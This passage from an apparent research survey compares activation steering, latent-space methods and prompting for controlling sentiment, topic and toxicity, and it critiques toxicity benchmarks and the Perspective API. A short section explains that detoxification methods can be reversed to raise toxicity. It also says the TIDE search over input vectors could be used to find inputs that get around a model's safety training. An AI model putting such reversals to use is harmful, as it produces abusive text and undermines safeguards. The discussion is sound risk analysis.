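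How much steering degrades a model depends on the steering's strength and on what researchers measure. In the toxicity test of Nguyen and colleagues, PID-AcT raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 9 per cent on Gemma2-2B and 6 per cent on Llama3-8B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 per cent on Gemma2-2B and from 65.3 to 64.5 per cent on Llama3-8B. Makarov found larger increases in perplexity at α = 3, where every map raised it by 23 to 37 per cent on harmless openings. Users with harmless requests would get this degradation without any benefit.

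ORBIT stayed within 3 percentage points of the unsteered model on most of six small tests of knowledge and reasoning. This suggests that it largely preserves general ability, although coherence fell by several points in the trait experiments.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, report larger losses on Gemma-2-9B. Adding a vector strongly enough to succeed in 30 to 40 per cent of cases reduced performance on other tasks by 10 to 20 per cent. Rotating activations in a fixed plane preserved performance but succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

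They explain the losses with the same geometry that makes attributes interfere. A steering vector also changes the state's position along every other direction that is not perpendicular to it, including directions that represent unrelated features f. For a move from h to x, they define the collateral damage as

$$\mathbb E\big[(f\cdot(x-h))^2\big]=(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

COAST uses a matrix Σ, estimated from the hidden states of ordinary text, to describe which directions matter. Steps of equal length can then do very different amounts of damage. On Qwen2.5-14B, this measure of damage had a correlation stronger than −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. COAST chooses the least damaging state among those that point far enough in the wanted direction, and adds 0.9 to 4 per cent to the computation required.

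### Sentence vectors and token vectors

A single steering vector needs less preparation than an autoencoder space. Gu and colleagues needed thousands of labelled sentences per attribute and had to train an encoder and a prefix network. Makarov averaged hidden states from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments without training anything, and Jin and colleagues fitted AcT from 72 pairs of examples per concept. LatentOps also needed few labelled sentences, but its autoencoder first had to learn from a large unlabelled collection. FLAS and UniSteer also need a large collection once, and can then accept a new attribute as a written description.

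Flows also take longer per token than simple vectors. An autoencoder method chooses its latent vector once per text, after which the generator only has to condition on a short prefix. Adding a fixed steering vector takes similarly little computation. On Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues measured 34.5 milliseconds per token with a steering vector and 34.1 without. FLAS took 51.8 milliseconds, 1.52 times as long as the unsteered model, because its network runs three times for every token. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the factor was 1.39. UniSteer needs 10 to 50 solver steps for each edit, but Shi and colleagues give no timings.

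The attribute-space experiments used GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters, while the steering studies here used much larger models, with 1 to 27 billion. A steering vector for Gemma-2-2B has just 2,304 numbers, but it works only for the model and layer it came from. The FLAS network also works with only one generator.

The most fundamental difference is that a latent vector in an autoencoder space determines more of the text than a steering vector does. The latent vector represents a whole sentence, influencing its subject and wording as well as its sentiment, and the program fixes it before generating the first token. A steering vector leaves the subject to the prompt and acts again at every token, so the same vector can be used for any request and a text of any length. But a steering vector is only a direction, so it doesn't provide a distribution of possible texts to sample from.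 Sampling different latent vectors can produce different kinds of positive text, whereas with a fixed steering vector all the variety has to come from the prompt and the generator's own sampling.

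## Detoxification

Most texts are not toxic to begin with, so detoxification has to change only a few of them, whereas sentiment and topic control have to change most. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports that the Perspective API scores about 4.3 per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training data as toxic, and 0.6 per cent of those in C4, a more heavily filtered collection of web text. A method can therefore have a low average toxicity score and still be unusable if it produces toxic text too often. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, suggests that even one toxic output in 100 would be a serious problem for most applications.

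The prompt is also more likely to work against the intended control in detoxification than in topic control. A user who wants text about sport seldom starts with words that steer the generator away from sport, but a prompt can easily be abusive or lead towards abuse. In the *GLaM* experiments, the toxicity of the continuation closely followed that of the prompt.

### Openings that provoke

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the usual test for detoxification in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, scored them for toxicity from 0 to 1 with the Perspective API, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of that scale. They split each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt, which a model continues for up to 20 tokens. Nearly 22,000 prompts score at least 0.5 and count as toxic, and about 77,000 count as non-toxic.

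Half of the original sentences were toxic as a whole, so more than a third of the openings labelled non-toxic must come from sentences that turned toxic later.

The test has two measures. With s for the Perspective score, P for the set of openings and x₁ to x₂₅ for 25 continuations of the opening c, the expected maximum toxicity and the probability of toxicity are

$$\frac1{|P|}\sum_{c\in P}\max_{i\le 25}s(x_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1{|P|}\sum_{c\in P}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_{i\le 25}s(x_i)\ge 0.5\Big]$$

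The first metric is the toxicity score of each opening's worst continuation, averaged over all openings. The second is the share of openings that produce at least one toxic continuation. Both are much stricter than an average over all continuations. If every continuation has a 1 per cent chance of being toxic, about 22 per cent of openings will produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

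With toxic openings, the small version of GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 and a toxicity probability of 0.88. With non-toxic openings, these figures were 0.51 and 0.48. GPT-3, which is over a thousand times larger, did no better, with probabilities of 0.87 for toxic openings and 0.50 for non-toxic ones.

Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts from which all five of their unmodified models produced at least one text scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity. For 327 of these, all the detoxified models did too. Many of the prompts were toxic themselves. Others were harmless but ended in an opening quotation mark or the first words of a set phrase, such as "full of". Later papers use a "challenging" subset of about 1,200 prompts.

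The table gives the probability of toxicity for some early detoxification methods. The upper rows come from Gehman and colleagues, and the lower rows come from Welbl and colleagues, who trained their own 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4.

| Model | Remedy | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | none | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | ban on a list of offensive words | 0.81 | 0.43 |
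| GPT-2 | further training on non-toxic text | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 | PPLM | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| C4 model | none | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| C4 model | toxic documents removed before training | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| C4 model | up to four attempts per text | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| C4 model | both | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Banning words hardly helps, because a model can still form insults from the remaining vocabulary. PPLM's figures probably understate its toxicity. It took 14 seconds per text, so Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per opening instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. If all non-toxic openings were equally risky, 25 draws would have raised its probability of at least one toxic continuation from 0.17 to about 0.37.

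The most effective single remedy, filtering the model's output, is also the simplest. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier gave a toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, they kept the one with the lowest score.

### Neutral openings

The latent-space papers report non-toxicity scores above 90 per cent, but the shared test uses neutral openings, so the scores are weak evidence of how the methods handle provocative ones. In the three-aspect comparison by Gu and colleagues, the version trained without the classification loss had the best non-toxicity score, 96.0 per cent, but it hardly produced complete text, and garbled text rarely contains insults.

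It is unclear whether the methods improve on an unsteered GPT-2, because neither Gu and colleagues nor the PriorControl paper included one in their comparisons. Figures from Gehman and colleagues allow a rough estimate. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the probability of at least one toxic text among 25 was 0.33, which means about 98 per cent of individual texts were non-toxic. The methods in the shared test score between 85 and 97 per cent. The texts in that test are longer (50 tokens instead of 20), which gives them more room for an offensive word, and the cut-off and the version of the Perspective API may also differ. Even so, an unsteered baseline would have been easy to run and might have matched or beaten the methods.

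Much of the toxicity that the shared test detects seems to be a by-product of asking for negative text. For intersection search, non-toxicity averages 96 per cent over the four combinations with positive sentiment and 86 per cent over the four with negative sentiment.

Human raters also ranked the methods differently from the Perspective API. They gave intersection search 4.71 out of 5 for non-toxicity, GeDi 4.59 and contrastive prefixes 4.40, but intersection search had the worst automatic score of the three. These ratings are all close to the maximum, which leaves little room to distinguish the methods. The activation-transport experiments are more informative because they used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

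### Detoxification at test time without training

TIDE, the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026), has the lowest toxicity rates on the challenging openings. It works while the model is in use and changes only the input vectors that represent the opening, not the generator's weights or hidden activations. If X is these vectors, f(X) is the model's continuation and h is a toxicity score, TIDE is designed to lower Φ(X) = h(f(X)).

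It cannot calculate the gradient of Φ, because the Perspective API returns only a number. So it estimates the gradient by trial. It adds random noise Uᵢ to the opening N times, generates and scores a continuation each time, and averages the noise in proportion to the change in score:

$$g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here μ is the size of the noise. Noise that made the continuation more toxic counts positively and noise that made it less toxic counts negatively, so g points towards higher toxicity. The program moves X a fixed distance in the opposite direction and repeats the procedure until the continuation scores below 0.5. It also keeps X's cosine similarity to the original vectors at 0.2 or above. This is a loose limit, since perpendicular vectors have a similarity of 0. Even so, when Saglam and Kalogerias converted the changed vectors back into tokens,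 they always recovered the original opening.

They tested TIDE on 1,199 challenging openings, generating three 20-token continuations for each. The temperature was 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its most likely token. The toxic rate is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5. RAD, the main competitor, uses a trained reward model to reweight the next-token probabilities. The table shows RAD at the strength that brings its perplexity closest to TIDE's. The last column gives the average maximum toxicity according to Detoxify, an open-source classifier.

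| Model | Toxic rate: unsteered | RAD | TIDE | Perplexity: unsteered | RAD | TIDE | Detoxify score: RAD / TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 12.0% | 0.3% | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.121 / 0.114 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 20.2% | 0.3% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.237 / 0.091 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.127 / 0.123 |

On GPT-2 Large, Saglam and Kalogerias also measured 56 per cent for DExperts, 25 per cent for GeDi and 6 per cent for DeStein, an activation-steering method whose perplexity was 8.7.

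The near-zero toxic rates follow almost directly from the design. The program lowers the Perspective score until it falls below 0.5, and the toxic rate counts texts scoring above 0.5. Detoxify scores give a fairer comparison, and on these TIDE's lead over RAD nearly disappears for GPT-2 and Llama. The lead stays large for Qwen, although RAD was run at its weakest setting there to match perplexities. Detoxify isn't fully independent of Perspective either, because it was trained on comments labelled by Jigsaw.

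The TIDE evaluation lacks an obvious comparison, drawing many continuations and keeping the least toxic one, which worked well for Welbl and colleagues. TIDE itself generates and scores many continuations, about 29 per opening on GPT-2 and 54 on Llama. Repeated draws would be nearly identical at a temperature of 0.1, so the comparison would need a higher temperature.

Saglam and Kalogerias ran TIDE at a temperature of 1.0, with 25 continuations per opening. The toxic rate fell from 99 per cent to zero on GPT-2 Large and from 64 per cent to zero on Qwen3-4B. Each evaluation of Φ had to average eight continuations because single continuations vary widely at this temperature. Perplexity barely changed on Qwen but rose from 7.7 to 14.0 on GPT-2.

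TIDE is slower than RAD, averaging 9 seconds per opening on Llama compared with 1 second for RAD, though half of the openings took TIDE less than 3.3 seconds. TIDE also needs direct access to the input vectors, so it can't be used with models that accept only text.

All these models are base models, trained to continue text and without any safety training. Saglam and Kalogerias chose them because they are more likely to turn toxic when provoked. The results therefore don't show how current instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chatbots, behave on the same openings. Such a model may treat half a sentence as a message to answer rather than text to continue, so a low toxicity score could reflect a refusal or a change of subject as well as a harmless continuation.

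### Text by and about minority groups

Detoxification can also make a model worse at harmless text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four methods to GPT-2 medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi and picking the least toxic of ten outputs. They then measured the model's perplexity on three groups of harmless tweets: tweets in African-American English, versions of the same tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

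PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minorities. With GeDi, the perplexity gap between the dialects widened as control grew stronger. Perplexity on African-American English was about 3 times that on White-Aligned English before detoxification and almost 400 times at the strongest setting.

Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled data. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments name the minorities they attack. A classifier trained on such labels learns to treat the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity, and a generator steered by that classifier avoids both. Xu and colleagues expect any control method that learns from such labels to have the same problem. That would include the latent-space methods, whose toxic and non-toxic examples come from a Jigsaw competition.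 However, the shared test has no openings in dialect that could reveal the problem. Sentiment control carries a similar risk, since sentiment data can be biased against some groups.

Perplexity may overstate the damage because it measures how well the steered model predicts someone else's tweet, and a strongly steered model assigns almost no probability to anything it has learned to avoid. At its usual strength, GeDi had nearly infinite perplexity on all the tweets, yet it still writes readable text. Xu and colleagues also concede that part of the increase in perplexity comes from training the methods on comments and testing them on tweets.

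The damage also showed up in generated text. Crowdworkers compared steered continuations of 50 tweet openings in each dialect with those of unsteered GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but quality usually fell, and it fell further with openings in African-American English. Raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often with those openings as with White-Aligned ones.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed toxic documents before training. Their strongest filter kept 22 per cent of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtered model predicted text about actresses less well than text about actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Prediction worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, and it worsened more for African-American English than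 for White-Aligned English.

Small differences in prediction do not rule out bias, as Welbl and colleagues show with a short argument about filtering outputs. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The probability of a text after filtering is then at least ε times what it was before, so for a text of n tokens the loss per token rises by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}$$

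With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is 0.046. A filter could discard 99 per cent of texts about women and hardly change the average loss.

Human judgements also cast doubt on the toxicity scores. Welbl and colleagues had three annotators rate each continuation, and on average the ratings improved along with the Perspective scores, so detoxification did work. But after strong detoxification, most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 were false positives. Among the strongest filter's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30 per cent contained the word "gay". Once a method has removed the obvious insults, lowering the score further may mainly remove mentions of minorities.

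The human ratings also weaken the finding on dialect. The Perspective API gave the filtered model a probability of toxicity of 0.22 with openings in African-American English and 0.14 with White-Aligned openings. Human raters put the average toxicity at 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference within the margin of error. Their averages before filtering were 0.11 and 0.10, so filtering reduced toxicity for both dialects. The raters also saw little loss of quality, with grammar, comprehensibility and consistency changing by at most 4 per cent.

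Welbl and colleagues think the trade-off is avoidable if classifiers become less biased, but later evidence on the classifier itself is not encouraging. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 241 papers that use or study the Perspective API, cite studies in which it flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often while missing much of the hate directed at minorities. In one of these studies, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues also note that the API was used both to label training data for methods such as DExperts and to evaluate the results. This means a method scores better if it learns and repeats the API's mistakes.

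TIDE limits one of these drawbacks by adjusting each opening separately. On BOLD, a set of 23,679 openings from Wikipedia, including some about people of different genders and ethnic groups, perplexity was almost unchanged on all four models tested. But TIDE still follows the Perspective score, so if a harmless continuation scores above 0.5 because it contains the word "gay", TIDE will steer away from it.

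### The end of the Perspective API

Jigsaw periodically retrained its Perspective API without giving version numbers or a list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues found in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) that comparing the same models at different times could lead to different conclusions. When they rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic, which reduced the number of toxic prompts by 49 per cent. The toxicity ranking of 37 models in HELM, a large set of language model tests, also changed.

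This drift makes a new method look better than it is if researchers score their own texts with a recent, more lenient version and copy a competitor's figures from an older paper. Saglam and Kalogerias avoided this by rerunning all the competing methods and scoring everything again.

Even a fixed version of the API makes mistakes. Gehman and colleagues compared its output with their own judgements and found 88 per cent agreement on 100 web documents but 80 per cent on 100 texts generated by GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88 per cent to justify their threshold of 0.5, although the 80 per cent figure is more relevant to generated text.

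The Perspective service is in its last month as of December 2026. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for new access and larger quotas in February and offers no help with migration. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. From January, nobody will be able to reproduce published Perspective scores, and TIDE will need another scorer to run.

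No replacement is equivalent. Hartmann and colleagues assess the main candidates:

- Detoxify has open weights, so researchers can fix a version. It learned from Jigsaw's competition data and therefore inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity, covers 7 languages where the API covered 18, and treats profanity as toxic whatever the tone.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free and has 13 fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind its name at any time, which would repeat the old problem.
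- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with open weights that judge a text by a written policy. Researchers can state exactly what they mean by toxic, but two studies with different policies measure different things.

For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with a fixed version. They also recommend that anyone who uses a language model as a judge publish its settings and instructions. To help connect new results with older ones, they have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see how its scores differ, but the archive cannot provide scores for newly generated text. Website operators are also turning to general language models. According to a reply in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software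 Discourse, customers now use a language model to screen posts.

### Turning the control around

A method that can lower toxicity can usually raise it. In *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*, putting the full weight on the toxic attribute made 79.5 per cent of the texts toxic, even though the prompts were neutral. Reversing the sign of a detoxification steering vector makes it steer towards toxicity, and DExperts needs a model fine-tuned on toxic text as its anti-expert. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web pages for comparison, its probability of toxicity without a prompt rose from 0.33 to 0.93.

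Withholding the toxic half of such a system would achieve little. Gu and colleagues have published their code and data, and the toxic comments come from a public competition, so anyone could encode them and find the toxic region again. Their ethics statement acknowledges that people could misuse text generation, but argues that controllable generation is a "powerful weapon for combating hate speech". They don't discuss the fact that their attribute space contains both the toxic and non-toxic directions.

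Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a user could reverse TIDE to raise the toxicity score instead of lowering it, but they see little malicious value in this because they work with base models that only continue text. Their argument is reasonable for GPT-2, which already produces toxic text from most toxic openings, but less convincing for instruction-tuned models with open weights. TIDE needs only the input vectors and a score, so a user could run the same search for inputs that get around a model's safety training, though their experiments do not test whether this would succeed.

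The risk of releasing a steering method therefore depends mostly on who controls the generator. If the weights are public, users can already fine-tune the model on toxic text, so a published steering method mainly saves them time. A company that runs the model on its own servers can use the same method more safely by fixing the steering direction and strength and accepting only text from users, not input vectors or control weights.

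## What the scores measure, and how the methods compare with prompting

Users want coherent text that a reader would recognize as positive, or as a report about business. Attribute relevance measures only whether a classifier assigns the intended label to the text, and in the shared test a method can score well by imitating data similar to the classifier's training data.

### Topics as one news archive defines them

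Because the topic classifier was also trained on AGNews, a generator that imitates the style of AGNews has an advantage over one that covers the same topic in another style. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* includes a PriorControl sample, generated for the prompt "The city" and the topic "world", that begins "The city of Abu Dhabi has declared independence from Iraq". The sample is nonsense, but it probably counted as world news because it reads like a news agency report.

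The sci/tech score barely tests anything. When the methods controlled one attribute at a time, all of them reached about 90 per cent or more on it. Even MUCOCO, with a perplexity of 382, scored 97.5. Lorandi and Belz's finding that each topic has its own yes-no classifier may explain this, since the sci/tech classifier can accept a text without having to prefer sci/tech to another topic. Averaging only the other three topics gives a stricter comparison:

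| Method | All four topics | Without sci/tech |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 70.6% | 61.3% |
| LatentOps | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| GeDi, original | 90.8% | 88.0% |
| Intersection search | 90.4% | 88.0% |
| PriorControl | 95.9% | 95.0% |

PriorControl's lead grows slightly. Human raters agree with this ranking. For topic, they gave PriorControl 4.10 out of 5, the search 3.42 and GeDi 3.40.

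The absolute scores are harder to trust. In the three-aspect test, the search scored 85 per cent for topic relevance, but raters gave its texts only 3.39 out of 5 for topic.

### Film reviews in place of news

All the sentiment examples in the shared test are film reviews, and the latent-space methods tend to produce film reviews even when asked for another topic. When asked for negative world news beginning with "Furthermore", the search produced a complaint about a film with no plot and poor characters. Gu and colleagues print eight samples for each method, one per combination. Three of the search's samples are about films, as are four from the semi-supervised contrastive prefixes, counting one about a television series, but none from PPLM or GeDi are.

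PriorControl also tends to produce text about films. Its printed sample of positive sci/tech text praises a film for showing how an internet user can become a great person. When only sentiment was specified, both printed samples were film reviews, although they began with "Furthermore" and "In summary".

The classifiers do little to penalize this. The sentiment classifier was trained on Yelp reviews, which resemble a film review more than a report of a budget cut. The topic classifier accepted 96 to 98 per cent of the texts the search produced for the sci/tech topic, although both printed samples are about films.

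Comparisons among the latent-space methods are fairly reliable because all of them were trained on the same reviews. Their lead over GeDi and PPLM on sentiment is less certain. Human raters also preferred the search to GeDi on sentiment, but they judged each attribute separately, so a hostile film review could get the top score for negative sentiment. Counting the outputs that mention a film would measure the problem, but neither paper reports this count.

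Methods that steer with classifiers, such as FUDGE, have a similar mismatch. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* proposes having the generator continue the prompts it will receive in use, labelling the results with a capable language model, and training the classifier on the labelled text. The classifier then also learns the labelling model's mistakes.

### Fluency and the human check

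Predictable text gets a lower, and so better, perplexity score, even when it is dull and repetitive. When Gu and colleagues joined separately trained prefixes, the generated texts had a perplexity of 55, less than half of GeDi's 117, though one sample contained the phrase "the first and the first of his world". The semi-supervised prefixes scored even lower, at 32. But human raters gave contrastive prefixes 2.26 out of 5 for fluency and GeDi 3.08, and Gu and colleagues call perplexity "relatively unreliable".

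Very high values are still informative, since MUCOCO's samples are full of fused and misplaced words. But raters slightly preferred PriorControl's fluency to the search method's, which shows that small differences in these values mean little.

The human ratings have their own weakness. The PriorControl paper reports a Fleiss' κ of 0.31, Gu and colleagues 0.36, and Liu and colleagues, in their work on MAGIC, 0.38. With P for the share of rating pairs that match exactly and Pₑ for the share expected by chance,

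$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

If chance alone would produce 25 per cent matches, a κ of 0.36 means that two raters gave the same mark about 52 per cent of the time. That agreement is low, but κ counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, and averaging over many texts cancels some of the noise. The papers give no error ranges for these averages, however, so only large gaps deserve much confidence, such as PriorControl's lead of 0.7 points over the search on single attributes.

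No human study directly compares PriorControl with the search when controlling several attributes at once. They can be compared indirectly through GeDi, because separate groups of raters compared each method with it. PriorControl beat GeDi by 0.98 points on sentiment and 0.31 on topic, while the search beat it by 0.51 and 0.67. The two methods therefore score about the same overall, which makes PriorControl's lead of nearly 5 percentage points in automatic relevance look doubtful.

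The results of the two LatentOps reproductions differ most on topic. LatentOps scores 68 per cent for topic relevance in the PriorControl paper but 85 per cent in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, with perplexities of 52 and 17 respectively. PriorControl's lead on topic is therefore 22 points or 4, depending on the reproduction. Hand-tuned weights make small differences between methods even less certain.

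### ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023

Two of the papers also tested whether a chat model could do the same job through prompting alone. The PriorControl paper asked a version of ChatGPT from before January 2023 for five sentences of 50 words with a given attribute and opening. Liu and colleagues asked the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for one sentence at a time with three attributes, and included three training sentences for each attribute as examples.

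| Test | System | Sentiment | Topic | Non-toxic | Perplexity | Distinctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | ChatGPT, 2022 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 98.4% | 14.3 | 41.7 |
| One attribute | PriorControl | 97.1% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 54.3 | 62.0 |
| Three attributes | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 97.4% | 83.5% | 96.6% | 18.7 | 53.9 |
| Three attributes | MAGIC | 94.5% | 88.5% | 94.7% | 43.4 | 53.3 |

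With three attributes, average relevance was nearly equal, at 92.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 92.6 per cent for MAGIC. MAGIC's figures come from the version trained on skewed data.

The chat models fell behind only on topic, largely because "world" in AGNews means foreign news. ChatGPT instead wrote about global affairs, describing cities as models for development or as places to study worldwide trends, and the classifier passed only 61 per cent of these texts. Even when given examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 61 per cent on world, against 83 for MAGIC. On the other three topics GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 91.0 per cent and MAGIC 90.4, so MAGIC's lead on topic comes entirely from world news. Explaining in the prompt what "world" means might have closed the gap.

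PriorControl's lead over the 2022 model is broader, since ChatGPT also scored only 72 per cent on sports and 79 per cent on business. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 96 per cent on sports, on the harder three-attribute task. The improvement came from either the examples or the newer model, but the two experiments do not show which.

The sentiment scores also don't distinguish between a gloomy subject and a negative opinion. When asked for negative text beginning with "The movie", ChatGPT described films that explore despair, inequality or failing politics, but didn't criticize them. PriorControl wrote hostile reviews. The classifier rated both kinds of text as negative almost every time, though a user could easily have wanted only one.

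Neither comparison included human ratings, but the PriorControl paper concedes that ChatGPT's sentences were better written and had fewer factual inconsistencies. It is still notable that systems built on GPT-2 medium came this close. But the chat models tested were early ones, and the results cannot be carried over to 2026 models.

### Instructions against control in later models

A fairer comparison applies prompting and control to the same generator. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* did this in 2024 with models of 7 billion parameters. The instruction was as plain as possible: continue the text and give it a positive sentiment. Crowdworkers scored 50 texts per method, or 20 for topic, from 1 to 10. NeuroLogic, one of the competing methods, completes the text for each candidate token and scores these completions before choosing. The results for the instruction-tuned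 version of Mistral 7B were:

| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 |
| Instruction with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 |
| Text written by one of the researchers | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 |

The plain instruction beat both control methods on every attribute and roughly matched the human writer. However, the scale leaves little room for differences, because the base version of Mistral scored 7.26 for positive sentiment with no control. Control methods did better on some requirements that a program can count. NeuroLogic produced exactly two sentences every time, while the instruction did so 92 per cent of the time. The study did not include a latent-space method.

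Activation steering has had similar results. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tested it at three levels of detail. For sentiment, the target might be enthusiasm at the broadest level, celebratory emphasis at the next, and the word "hooray" at the narrowest. The test scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it matched the target, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The table gives the harmonic mean of these scores for sentiment. RePS is a steering vector trained on pairs of good and bad answers.

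| Method | Gemma-2-9B: broad | Manner | Exact word | Llama-3.1-8B: broad | Manner | Exact word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Instruction only | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 | 3.34 | 3.09 | 2.69 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.35 | 3.24 | 2.71 | 3.54 | 3.42 | 3.04 |
| Difference of means | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.00 |
| RePS | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 | 2.78 | 2.73 | 0.78 |

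The trained vector roughly matched a plain instruction for broad sentiment on Gemma, but not on Llama. It could not reliably produce a particular word. The paper suggests that this weakness also helps explain why prompting usually beats steering on AxBench (2025), where the concepts are often narrow. The comparison seems reasonably fair to steering, because the researchers used separate validation questions to choose the steering strength.

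*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that how well steering works also depends on the kind of target. The study steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours by adding a difference-of-means vector at one layer, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. On public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a general disposition but cannot supply knowledge. Positive sentiment is such a disposition, whereas writing about a topic such as business also requires suitable content.

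Steering made the answers much worse. Relevance, meaning whether the answer addresses the user's question, averaged 44.0 with steering and 78.6 and 82.4 with the two prompted models. Coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all trials, and the study tried steering strengths from 1 to 20, with quality near zero at the top of that range. If the averages include the highest strengths, they exaggerate the damage at a sensible strength. One figure caption names Llama 2 70B as the prompted model, so it is not quite certain that steering and prompting used the same generator.

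In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt, unlike a fixed steering vector, changes the hidden states of some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They therefore trained small models to imitate the prompt by estimating a separate steering strength for each token from its hidden state. This method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when the text had to stay coherent, and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on personas. It still needs a successful prompt to learn from, so it does not make prompting obsolete.

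### Reasons to work inside the model

The most obvious advantage of steering over prompting is that its strength can be adjusted gradually, because a number can change more smoothly than an instruction. *Persona Dosing* supports this for averages over many answers, but in *SENSESHIFT* a large prompted model did better than small steered ones on single sentences. There is also no easy way to avoid calibrating each trait. Bas and Novak found no relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples are and how well steering works (the correlation was −0.05).

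Control inside the model might also be harder for users to override than a prompt, because they can contradict an instruction but a steering vector acts whatever they write. There is some evidence that steering can produce behaviour that instructions do not. Bas and Novak used it to raise the score for hallucination over 60 points above what prompting achieved, although for misaligned behaviours as a group the gain over a prompted Llama was only 2 points. None of the comparisons above includes a user who deliberately tries to undo the control. Plain instructions also worked well on the provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts, where they beat FUDGE and NeuroLogic. If steering makes a model ignore the user's question, that resistance is undesirable.

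Saving prompt space is a minor advantage, because a prompt can work well without examples. Nine example sentences, as in the GPT-3.5 test, take up several hundred tokens, but examples add little. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Gemma's average score was 3.10 with a plain instruction and 3.12 with three examples. An instruction of a dozen words uses few tokens and little computation, and a program can compute its keys and values once and store them, as it does with a trained prefix. A steering vector takes up no space in the prompt, but a prefix of 20 positions takes up more than such an instruction.

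The last possible advantage over prompting is variety. PriorControl scored 62 for distinctness and ChatGPT scored 42. But ChatGPT wrote five sentences in answer to one request, and they tended to share a pattern in which the movie "explores", "discusses" or "examines" some social problem. Length does not explain the gap, since ChatGPT's sentences were shorter than requested and shorter texts usually repeat less. When Liu and colleagues requested one sentence at a time and gave examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same as MAGIC (53.9 and 53.3). Nonsense can also raise the distinctness score if it is varied, as in PriorControl's report that a city called "Cheuba" had entered a marathon fundraising campaign.
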